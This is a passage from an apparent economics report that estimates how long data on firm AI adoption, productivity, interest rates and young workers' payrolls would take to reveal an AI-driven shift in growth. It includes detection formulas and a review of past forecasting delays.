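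### What surveys of firms imply for the adoption lag

Every two weeks, the US government asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms said they had, according to the US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37%. Use increased over the period among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

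In the headline share of firms using AI, a corner shop counts as much as a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption around the turn of the year at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is a better guide to output, but neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI. A firm that uses it for one business function counts the same as one that has reorganised around it.

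The trend is hard to read because the survey's wording changed in November 2025. The survey used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function. Under the old wording, adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Under the new wording, it rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper cited by TechInformed.

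Half of all firms would be using AI in about five years if adoption rises three percentage points every six months, but in less than two years if it grows 68% a year. That difference is large enough to determine whether L is positive, and half a year of data under the new wording is not enough to tell which rate is right.

The survey also asks firms about their plans to use AI over the next six months, and these plans have become more accurate predictors. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to rise by more than 25%, but it rose by 14%. At the start of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption in June matched this. Just over 20% expected to be using it by the second quarter of 2026, which was close to the actual share. Firms' plans might therefore give about six months' warning of a surge in adoption,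 although its effect on output would still be uncertain.

Deeper use of AI has not led many more firms to report higher profits from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among firms with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were using AI agents at scale in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller firms, the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37% thought it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before.

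Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI, compared with about one firm in five in the government survey. Over a third of the organisations in McKinsey's sample were very large, which probably explains some of the difference. McKinsey's respondents also gave their opinions rather than figures from their organisations' financial accounts.

Profit is an imperfect guide to output. If competing firms all produce more with AI and cut their prices, customers gain but profits may not change. The flat 37% is therefore weak evidence that AI has not raised output. It is better evidence that organisations take more than a year to turn individual gains into results they can identify, which suggests that adoption of current AI lags by at least that long. About a fifth of respondents also said the cost of running AI limited their use of it, so they would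 probably use less if developers moved chips to research and raised prices.

### From more code to more software

In software, much of the gain on a task can disappear before the product is finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, as they began using successive AI tools. It compared each developer with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. A comparison with developers at the same point in time could have understated the effect, because many who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

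The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of activity | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

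Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. The total number of new apps in four large app marketplaces also rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the additional apps were poor, or customers need longer to find them.

Demirer and his co-authors attribute the pattern to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so neither easily replaces the other. In Davidson's formula, this corresponds to a ρ of −3 instead of the −0.5 he assumed. Automating half of all tasks could then multiply output by at most 2.5, instead of 8.

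This is strong evidence against treating current AI as a perfect substitute for people, at least in software. It also suggests that g will stay small until AI takes over the remaining human stages, and could then rise abruptly. Whether L shrinks depends on what happens inside AI companies, which also have to review code. If the same bottlenecks slow AI research, they will delay full automation too.

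The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where there may be a lot of activity. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding agents. Such a decision can lower measured output at first. If a firm spends $100,000 to build software it would have bought for $1 million, the accounts may record less investment, at least until people and money move to other uses, even though the firm has the same software.

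### Putting numbers on g and L

For a single industry, a simple estimate of g is:

g = industry's share of GDP × rise in its output due to AI / years over which it rises

If software were 3% of GDP and AI raised its real output by 30% over four years, g would be about 0.2 percentage points. Using the 180% rise in commits instead would give about 1.4 points, so the estimate depends heavily on whether output is measured by commits or finished products. Even the lower figure may be too high, because more releases do not necessarily mean more value.

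In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated economy-wide growth from 2025 to 2045 for the research organisation RAND. When AI remains a tool that helps people, it adds an average of only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. When AI agents can replace people and developers can copy them freely, annual growth is on average 3.8 points higher than with tools. The median difference is smaller, at 2.6 points, because a few runs with explosive growth pull up the average.

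The gains come mostly from replacing researchers rather than assisting them. Where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, growth by 2045 is 25 points or more above the tool scenario, while partial replacement brings much smaller gains. This is partly because the model makes human population growth the bottleneck when AI is only a tool. If the model is roughly right, a g of several points begins only around the time AI takes over research, and L for a shift of that size is close to zero or negative.

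A smaller shift could begin sooner. Suppose AI currently adds 0.2 points a year to growth, as in Sytsma's tool scenario, and that its contribution multiplies by k each year. The lead for a chosen g is then:

L = years until full automation − ln(g/0.2) / ln(k)

For a g of one percentage point, the contribution has to grow fivefold.

| Annual growth of AI's contribution | Years until g reaches one point | L if full automation is 1.5 years away | L if full automation is 3 years away |
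|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2.3 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Triples | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Grows fivefold | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The starting value comes from a model rather than measured output, and none of the surveys provides a value for k. Still, the table shows how little time there is if full automation is close. If it is three years away and AI's contribution triples annually, L is a year and a half. A J-curve that kept the gains out of the statistics for eighteen months would reduce L to zero.

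## How many quarters it takes to detect a change in growth

If an observer needs n quarters of data to recognise a growth shift, and P is the publication delay, the detection delay is:

D in years = n/4 + P

In the United States, P is about 0.1 years, barring disruption. The Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after a quarter ends and revises it in each of the next two months. Labour productivity follows about a week after the first GDP figure. For the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics scheduled its first productivity estimate for 5 November, 36 days after the quarter ended, and the revision for 8 December. The 2025 government shutdown delayed that year's third-quarter productivity report until January 2026 (Reynolds 2026, *BLS Preliminary Q3 2025 Productivity Report Highlights Gains*). Except for very large shifts, nearly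 all of D is inference delay.

### A sudden, lasting shift

Quarterly productivity growth is very noisy. Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* calculates that between 1947 and 2006, the annualised rate (the growth if the quarter's pace lasted a year) was above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters. Averaging over several quarters reduces the noise. If a single quarter's growth has a standard deviation of σ around the trend, the average of n quarters has one of σ/√n.

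Suppose an observer knows the old trend and raises the alarm when average growth exceeds it by more than 1.645 × σ/√n. Ordinary fluctuations would cause a false alarm 5% of the time. For a real shift of g points to set off the alarm 80% of the time, g has to exceed that threshold by another 0.842 × σ/√n. Adding the two terms and solving for n gives:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ / g)²

With an illustrative σ of 3 percentage points, detecting a 2-point shift in growth takes (2.487 × 3 / 2)² ≈ 13.9 quarters, which rounds up to 14.

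Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, measured σ from the official productivity series. It was 3.61 points from 1948 to mid-2002 as a whole, but it fell from 4.19 before 1974 to 2.99 between 1974 and 1995, and to 2.53 after that. The table shows the number of quarters needed for each of these values except 2.99, which gives the same results as 3.

| Growth shift (points) | σ = 3 (illustrative) | σ = 3.61 (1948–2002) | σ = 4.19 (1948–73) | σ = 2.53 (1996–2002) |
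|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 81 | 109 | 40 |
| 2 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With σ at 3 and P at 0.1 years, D is about 14 years for a 1-point shift, 3.6 years for a 2-point shift and four months for a 10-point shift. A shift that begins mid-quarter takes slightly longer to detect, because the first quarter's figure includes only part of it.

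The size of the shift matters most in the formula, since halving g quadruples n. The measured values of σ predate both the financial crisis and the pandemic, so anyone using the formula today should measure σ again.

The 5% false-alarm rate is a scientific convention and may be too strict for a warning. Someone who could respond cheaply, such as by commissioning an inquiry, might tolerate false alarms 20% of the time. The formula then uses 0.842 twice. With a σ of 3, the number of quarters falls from 56 to 26 for a shift of 1 point, and from 14 to 7 for a shift of 2 points. A government considering a costly pause in AI development would probably want the stricter test.

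### A shift that builds up

AI is unlikely to raise growth by its full amount overnight. If the shift grows by s points every quarter, it is s in the first quarter, 2s in the second and so on. The best test gives later quarters more weight because they contain more of the shift. With the same error rates as before, n is the smallest number that satisfies:

s² × (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≥ (2.487 × σ)²

| Rise in the shift each quarter (points) | Quarters needed, σ = 3 | Size of the shift by then (points) | Quarters needed, σ = 2.53 |
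|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 2.6 | 23 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.0 | 5 |

A shift in growth that builds by 1 point a quarter takes 6 quarters to detect, and one that builds by 0.25 points a quarter takes 14. By contrast, a constant shift takes about 16 times as long to detect if it is one-fourth as large. The choice of weights makes little difference, since a plain average would take 15 quarters instead of 14 to detect the slower build-up.

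The same method works for a shift that grows by a constant factor. The earlier calculation of the economic lead assumed that AI now adds 0.2 points a year to growth and that this contribution multiplies annually. From that starting point, with a σ of 3, the shift would become detectable after 18 quarters if the contribution doubles each year, 12 if it triples and 9 if it grows fivefold. By then AI would be adding 4.5 to 7.5 points a year. In the tripling case, the contribution passes 1 point after a year and a half, but the shift is not detectable until a year and a half later.

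### Why detection usually takes longer than the formula implies

The formula treats the old trend as known, but whether growth appears to have risen depends on which period is used as the baseline. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that American productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is 0.6 points above the earlier trend and slightly below the later one.

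Even if 1.5% were certainly the right baseline, the faster growth since 2019 would not set off the alarm. With a σ of 3, average growth over those 27 quarters would have to exceed the baseline by 0.95 points, and the actual difference is 0.7. The latest quarter's annualised growth of 3.6% is also far below the 6.4% needed to set off the alarm in a single quarter.

If the observer has to estimate the baseline from m earlier quarters, the uncertainty of that estimate adds to the noise:

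1/n = 1/n₀ − 1/m

Here n₀ is the number of quarters needed with a known baseline, before rounding. With seven years of earlier data (m = 28), a 2-point shift takes 28 quarters to detect instead of 14, and a 3-point shift takes 8 instead of 7. A 1-point shift never becomes detectable because the baseline is too uncertain. A longer history would help only if the trend had been stable throughout.

The formula also assumes that quarters are independent. If a fifth of each quarter's deviation from trend carries over into the next, a 1-point shift takes 84 quarters to detect instead of 56. If strong quarters tend to precede weak ones to the same degree, it takes 38. The formula probably underestimates the wait because of the business cycle. Productivity tends to rise sharply at the start of a recovery, and several strong quarters in a row can look like a new trend.

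The calculation also assumes that the observer knows when the shift began and how it develops, and runs only one test. In practice people check the figures every quarter. Someone who tested each quarter separately at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in five years with no change in growth. Keeping the five-year chance at 5% means raising the critical value from 1.645 to about 2.8, which roughly doubles the number of quarters needed to detect a change. Overlapping averages need a smaller correction because successive tests share most of their data. Not knowing the start date also delays detection, because if growth shifted halfway through the averaging period, the average includes only half the shift.

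Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, checked how a more realistic test performs. He generated thousands of artificial histories resembling Canadian output per worker, with trend growth of 1.4% a year (the average over his whole sample) and σ of only about 1.7 (its level since the late 1980s). He then added lasting shifts of different sizes. The baseline and the effect of one quarter's growth on the next had to be estimated, but he supplied the shift's correct start date.

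| Shift in Canadian growth (points) | Wait for roughly a 50% chance of detection | Same wait by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 5 years | 4 years |
| 1.4 | about 6 quarters | 4 quarters |
| 2.8 | less than 4 quarters | 1 quarter |

For the right-hand column, 0.842 becomes zero because the chance of detection is 50% instead of 80%. The formula gives the right order of magnitude but is too optimistic even compared with the simulations, which also assume a known start date and no data revisions.

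Van Norden's results from real Canadian data were much less clear. He found strong evidence of a change in trend in data from early 2001, but that evidence had disappeared by the start of 2002. Evidence for a break in early 1999 lasted until a GDP revision in May 2002 removed it. A change that is significant at the 5% level may therefore no longer be significant a year later.

### Adding wages and consumption

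One way to shorten the inference delay is to use more than one series. Kahn and Rich, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, combined output per hour with hourly pay and with consumption divided by hours worked, all adjusted for inflation. Standard growth theory implies that the three share a long-run trend, because lasting gains in productivity eventually raise both pay and spending. Their model splits each series into three parts:

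series = shared trend + shared business cycle + its own noise

The model also includes hours worked to help identify the business cycle. Trend growth switches between a high regime of about 2.9% a year and a low regime of about 1.3%, and each new month or quarter of data changes the probability of being in each regime.

By the formula, detecting a shift of 1.6 points with a σ of 3 takes 22 quarters of productivity data alone. Using all three series would cut this to 8 if they were equally noisy and their noise were independent. The real gain is smaller, since an error in measuring prices, for example, could affect all three. But the extra data mattered for detecting the acceleration of the 1990s. When Kahn and Rich used only productivity and hours worked, their model still put the probability of high growth at about a half in 2002, compared with 97% when they used all four series.

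Kahn and Rich wrote in the January 2003 version of their paper that their method would have detected the 1990s acceleration within two years, but in the October version they reduced this to one quarter. The one-quarter figure is easy to misread because it measures how far the method lagged behind hindsight, using a lenient threshold of 50%. Looking back from 2002, the probability of high growth first passed 50% in the second quarter of 1998. Using only data up to that quarter, the probability would have been 45%, and one more quarter of data would have raised it to 63%.

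The model was much slower by stricter standards. In the January version, the probability passed 95% only with data for the end of 1999, a year later than it did with hindsight. The model dates the acceleration in productivity to the third quarter of 1997, three quarters before the shared trend appears to change. The probability took a year from then to reach 63%. Average productivity growth had already picked up in 1996, so the full delay may have been even longer.

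Both 2003 versions also used information that nobody had at the time, because Kahn and Rich used revised data and estimated the two growth rates from the whole period, including the acceleration they were trying to detect. In 2006 they repeated the exercise with the figures available each August. The probability of high growth rose distinctly in 1998 and was close to its final level by 1999. They concluded that their method would have given a first sign within a year and a conclusive one within two. This is the best of their three estimates to use for D because it is based on the data an observer would have seen.

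The extra series also caused false alarms. In the January 2003 version, the probability of a return to high growth reached 72% in 1977, 82% in 1986 and 67% in 1992, but adding later data lowered it to 10% or less in each case. Kahn and Rich thought a real-time test would have produced weaker false alarms, because it would not have included the high growth of the late 1990s. But in 2005 weak growth in hourly pay made their model point towards a slowdown, until the BLS revised the pay figures upwards.

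The model looked even less reliable as later data came in. According to van Norden, the estimated probability that the economy was in the low-growth regime in the first quarter of 2006 rose from well under 10% in September 2006 to well over 95% by December 2008, then fell to under 60% fifteen months later.

AI may be a problem for this method, because the method depends on pay and productivity rising together in the long run. If AI replaces workers, output per hour could grow quickly while pay lags behind, and the weak pay would count as evidence against a higher trend in the model. The Tribune reports that hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as much as productivity. Labour's share of output fell to 53%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These figures do not establish that AI is the cause, but they weaken the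 case for using pay to confirm a rise in productivity. Data published sooner than the quarterly accounts may be more useful.

### How slowly forecasters learned

US productivity growth slowed by about 1.5 percentage points around 1973. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates that forecasters published at the time. The president's Council of Economic Advisers put the trend at 2.8% in 1970, and lowered its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. It took around five years to recognise the full extent of the slowdown.

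Forecasters were similarly slow in the 1990s. The table gives their estimates of long-run productivity growth, in percent a year, at the start of selected years.

| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters (average) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

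Economists now date the acceleration to the middle of the decade, but most of the upward revision came in 2000. Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces the pattern:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If growth jumped to a new level and stayed there, this rule's estimate would take almost six years to close half the gap to that level. Putting a small weight on new data is reasonable if large yearly swings are common and the trend seldom moves much. With a weight of about 0.22, the estimates fluctuated more than the forecasters' did.

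The rule matches the 1990s well only when applied to the data forecasters had at the time. The official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 rose from 0.7% in January 1997 to 2.7% by January 2000. That revision was larger than the change in trend forecasters were trying to detect, and part of it came from a new method of measuring output that took effect in late 1999. The published data showed no sign of an acceleration until early 1999, so even a perfect statistical test would have missed it before then. Excessive caution therefore doesn't fully explain the forecasters' delay.

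### Revisions and hindsight

Better first estimates would have helped in the 1990s, but they would usually remove only a small part of the uncertainty about trend growth. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, studied 408 successive editions of the labour productivity series, going back to 1968, and 32 editions of total factor productivity. Their model divides growth into a slowly drifting trend and a temporary cycle, and allows for errors in each release. They measured how much uncertainty about one year's trend remains as more data arrive. The table shows this remaining uncertainty as a percentage of the variance before any figures for that year are available.

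| Data available | Labour productivity | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate for the year | 81% | 87% |
| All later revisions for the year as well | 67% | 78% |
| About another decade of growth figures as well | 26% | 36% |

Revisions to the year's own figures remove 14 percentage points of the uncertainty for labour productivity and 9 for total factor productivity. Data on growth in later years remove about 40 percentage points for each. Even an observer who knew this year's growth exactly would have to wait to find out whether it continued. After a decade, the standard error for labour productivity is still about half its initial value.

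Goto and colleagues are less certain about the importance of revisions than these figures suggest. When they changed the starting assumptions of their statistical method, the weights on revisions were small and negative, rather than large and positive as in the main results. The finding that hindsight matters more than revisions seems more reliable, because later growth would be informative even if every first estimate were perfect.

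Their model generally detects changes in trend a few years late and sometimes finds false ones around recessions. Its estimates seldom change much after five years, but official estimates can change much later. The Congressional Budget Office originally estimated trend growth in total factor productivity for 1999 at 1.3%, then doubled that estimate in a revision published in 2021.

Total factor productivity figures also come out later, because the BLS publishes them annually. In recent years it has released the first figures in the spring and a revision in the autumn. If AI began to raise total factor productivity in January, the first annual figure to reflect the change would appear more than a year later.

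### Why a very large shift would be easier to detect

All of this historical evidence comes from shifts of one or two points. A shift of 10 points would be much easier to detect, because the number of quarters required is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. A shift ten times as large takes a hundredth as many quarters. Uncertainty about the baseline would also matter little, since growth of 12% is far above trend whether the trend is 1.5% or 2.2%.

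Revisions would rarely hide a 10-point change in growth. In Goto and colleagues' data, the first and last estimates of a year's labour productivity growth typically differ by about 1 percentage point. An error of that size can completely hide a 1-point change, but only about a tenth of a 10-point change.

The methods that worked for small shifts would also be wrong for explosive growth. If growth jumped by 10 points, the rule from Edge and colleagues would apply a weight of 0.115 and raise the estimated trend by only 1.15 points in the first year. When ordinary yearly fluctuations are 1.5 points, that weight implies that the trend typically moves by less than 0.2 points a year, so the rule treats almost any large jump as temporary. Kahn and Rich's model has no regime for 12% growth, since its higher regime is 2.9%. Forecasters would presumably abandon both methods after seeing such figures,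 so their slowness in the 1970s and 1990s is weak evidence that they would take years to notice explosive growth.

The formula's answer of one quarter may be too low, because nobody has measured σ during a rapid automation of the economy and it might be much higher than 3. New products would make prices harder to measure, and industries might adopt AI in bursts. If σ doubled to 6, a 10-point shift would take 3 quarters to detect and a 5-point shift would take 9.

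A rebound from a recession can also produce a single quarter of very fast growth. US GDP grew at an annualised rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns, and a test based on that quarter alone would have given a false alarm. With σ at 3, waiting for another quarter of very fast growth would raise D for a 10-point shift from about four months to about seven.

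## Indicators that move sooner than GDP and productivity

GDP and productivity figures would reveal a 10-point shift in growth within months, but would take years to reveal a 2-point shift. Other economic series could shorten the detection delay, D. Some come out monthly or daily, and some cover only the part of the economy where AI matters most, so the rest of the economy does not mask a change there. Financial market prices can move before growth does because investors act on what they expect. But most of these series also respond to events unrelated to AI, so faster detection usually brings more false alarms.

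### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus listed changes that economic data should show as an economy approaches explosive growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he concluded that the singularity was not near. The paper's 2017 draft defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year.

His argument depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, information capital makes up a growing share of all inputs as it gets cheaper. Because the economy can produce more of it, growth then accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, labour continues to limit growth, and even very fast progress in computing eventually stops making a difference. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive each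 year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

| What should happen before a singularity | Result in the 2017 draft | Time until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | About 100 years |
| The capital stock rises ever faster relative to output | Negative | – |
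| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Productivity accelerates outside information technology, because official figures miss gains within it | Negative | – |

The dates come from extending past trends. In the simulation, growth passes 20% once capital receives about 80% of income. Labour's share of US output was 53% in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47% for capital. Nordhaus found that capital's share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would take about 70 years to go from 47% to 80%.

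Extending the trend is a poor way to date a singularity, because it assumes the acceleration the tests are meant to detect will not happen. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. That is nearly four percentage points a year, as much as eight years of Nordhaus's trend. The speed of the change is therefore a better signal than the level. But GDP growth also rises to 15% a year in that scenario, so capital's share might not give warning much sooner than GDP.

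Nordhaus expected plenty of warning before machines took over all of labour's income. That expectation is reasonable for a process that takes decades and involves the whole economy. It is much less reassuring if AI research is automated first, since AI researchers earn only a tiny share of the economy's income.

### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, headed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, has turned Nordhaus's tests into a scoreboard that it updates monthly. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes this Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 US indicators. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It dropped two because they are hard to measure. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because theory does not settle which way the ratio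 should move. Nordhaus expected it to rise, but the lab thinks each unit of capital might eventually produce so much that the ratio falls.

The lab classifies each indicator in four steps:

1. It fits a straight trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, and estimates how far deviations from the trend carry over from one period to the next.
2. It generates many artificial histories from this fit and fits a new trend to each one, which allows for uncertainty about the baseline.
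3. From each new fit, it simulates values for the years after 2019.
4. It compares a one-year average of the real data with one-year averages of the simulated values.

An indicator at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of an AI-driven transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. An indicator at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against such a transformation. The results on 1 July 2026 were as follows.

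| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of labour productivity and of total factor productivity; energy consumption; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along the whole supply chain |

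The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. The neutral result for labour productivity is stronger evidence against a large shift than a small one. With quarterly noise of 3 points, a one-year average has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. After a year, a 5-point shift would leave the indicator in the neutral range less than 1% of the time, and a 2-point shift about 31% of the time.

### How many false alarms to expect

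If the 12 indicators were independent and nothing had changed, an average of 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 of them would reach the 80th percentile by chance. The probability that at least one would reach the 95th is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A single strong indicator is therefore almost as likely as not in any given year. Over five separate years, the chance of seeing at least one rises to 95%.

In July 2026, six of the 12 indicators were at or above the 80th percentile. If the indicators were independent, six or more would reach that level by chance only about 2% of the time. But they overlap. For example, electricity is part of energy use, and a boom in software investment raises two of the asset shares at once. Overlap makes false alarms rarer, but each one tends to involve more indicators. As an extreme case, suppose the 12 indicators were really four independent groups of three identical series. The average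 number above the 80th percentile would still be 2.4, and the chance of at least one strong indicator would fall from 46% to 19%, but the chance of six or more above the 80th percentile would rise from 2% to 18%.

The percentiles are also misleading for series that were already rising. The lab centres its simulations on the trend's level in 2010 instead of extending the trend, so that a persistent rise counts as evidence. For example, suppose a share has risen by 0.3 points a year since 2010 and usually fluctuates around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level, which is more than three standard deviations, even though the trend hasn't changed. According to the lab, both strong indicators continue long-running upward trends. They fit a gradual shift from labour to capital that began well before modern AI and are weak evidence of any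 recent change.

Averaging growth over a year makes false alarms less frequent but delays real ones. If growth jumps by 10 points, the one-year average rises by only 2.5 points after the first quarter. With quarterly noise of 3 points and a known baseline, the average takes two quarters to have an 80% chance of reaching the 95th percentile of its no-change distribution, while a single-quarter test takes one. A one-year window also never holds more than four quarters of evidence, so for a 3-point shift, the chance that a reading passes this threshold stays at about 64% after the first year, however long the shift lasts. Because successive windows overlap, a false alarm tends to persist for several updates, which can look like confirmation.

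Of the Tracker's 12 indicators, only the interest rate is much faster than GDP. Several of the others are slow. The government publishes its figures for the stock of business assets only once a year, so the Tracker's monthly updates add little to those series. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators.

### Real interest rates

A real interest rate is an interest rate after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. In standard theory:

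real interest rate = β + η × expected growth of consumption + annual risk of extinction

Here β (impatience) and η (how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer) are the same as in GATE. If η is 1, a rise of 10 percentage points in expected growth raises the rate by the same amount.

Even a modest chance of a boom should visibly raise long-term real interest rates. Suppose investors come to see a 20% chance that AI will raise annual growth by 10 percentage points during the second half of the next decade. With η at 1, the ten-year real rate should rise by about 0.8 points. A simple average would suggest 1 point, but the rise is slightly smaller because a bond's fixed payment is most valuable if the boom never comes.

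Bond markets publish the rate every trading day with no revisions, and it could rise before growth changes, so D could be negative. Daily yields are better for this signal than the Tracker's one-year average, because a sudden one-point rise would lift that average by only a quarter of a point within three months.

The Tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated this yield neutral in the June 2026 version, but had changed the rating to mild evidence by 1 July. Both times, the lab described the rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. The new rating probably reflects a small move across the 80th percentile.

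The same yield has risen for other reasons. Its rise from about −1% in 2021 to about 2.5% in late 2023 was four times the increase in the example above, and happened mainly because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. Government borrowing can also push the yield up, and so can borrowing to build data centres, even if the data centres turn out to be a bad investment.

The theory is open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For instance, if AI led to treatments that greatly extended life, an extra dollar might be worth more to rich people in the future than it is now, so they would want to save. The effect of extinction risk is doubtful too. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely may still save, because the savings will matter if it doesn't happen.

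People might also save to have more power or income after AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households whose share of the AI workforce depends on their wealth when AI is invented. In the model, competition for wealth raises interest rates further, with one-year rates of 10% to 16% instead of about 3%. If this mechanism is important, the absence of very high rates is stronger evidence that most investors do not expect transformative AI soon.

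Interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors may be wrong. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, and they suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. We cannot tell which from interest rates. Investors also do not see what AI companies keep secret. A rise in rates would therefore be a useful reason to look closer, but low rates are little reassurance.

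### Payrolls of young workers in exposed jobs

Employment data can reveal AI's effects on particular groups of workers long before total employment changes. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations in which AI could do many of the tasks, such as software development, with those in which it could do fewer, such as home health care.

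Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. The gap among young workers comes mostly from firms hiring fewer of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

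A rough calculation shows why this measure can move much earlier than productivity. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the sample. If three fifths of them are in exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall is about 0.8% of all employment. If AI does all of the missing work and the people who would have done it are equally productive elsewhere, productivity growth would be about 0.2 percentage points a year higher over the period. By the formula for a sudden shift, it would take more than three centuries to detect an increase of that size in quarterly productivity data.

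The publication delay is short as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues released the June figures on 12 August, six weeks after the month ended, and a public dashboard now appears every month. The inference delay has been longer. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and earlier declines probably had other causes. The researchers first reported the pattern in August 2025, so at least eight months passed between a significant decline and a public warning. A similar warning would probably come sooner now that the dashboard exists.

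Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises the main studies. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler also find that firms are hiring a smaller share of junior workers in jobs exposed to AI, but that exposure to remote work can explain the pattern. AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap remains after they control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. They measure employment rather than the junior share of hiring, which might account for part of the disagreement.

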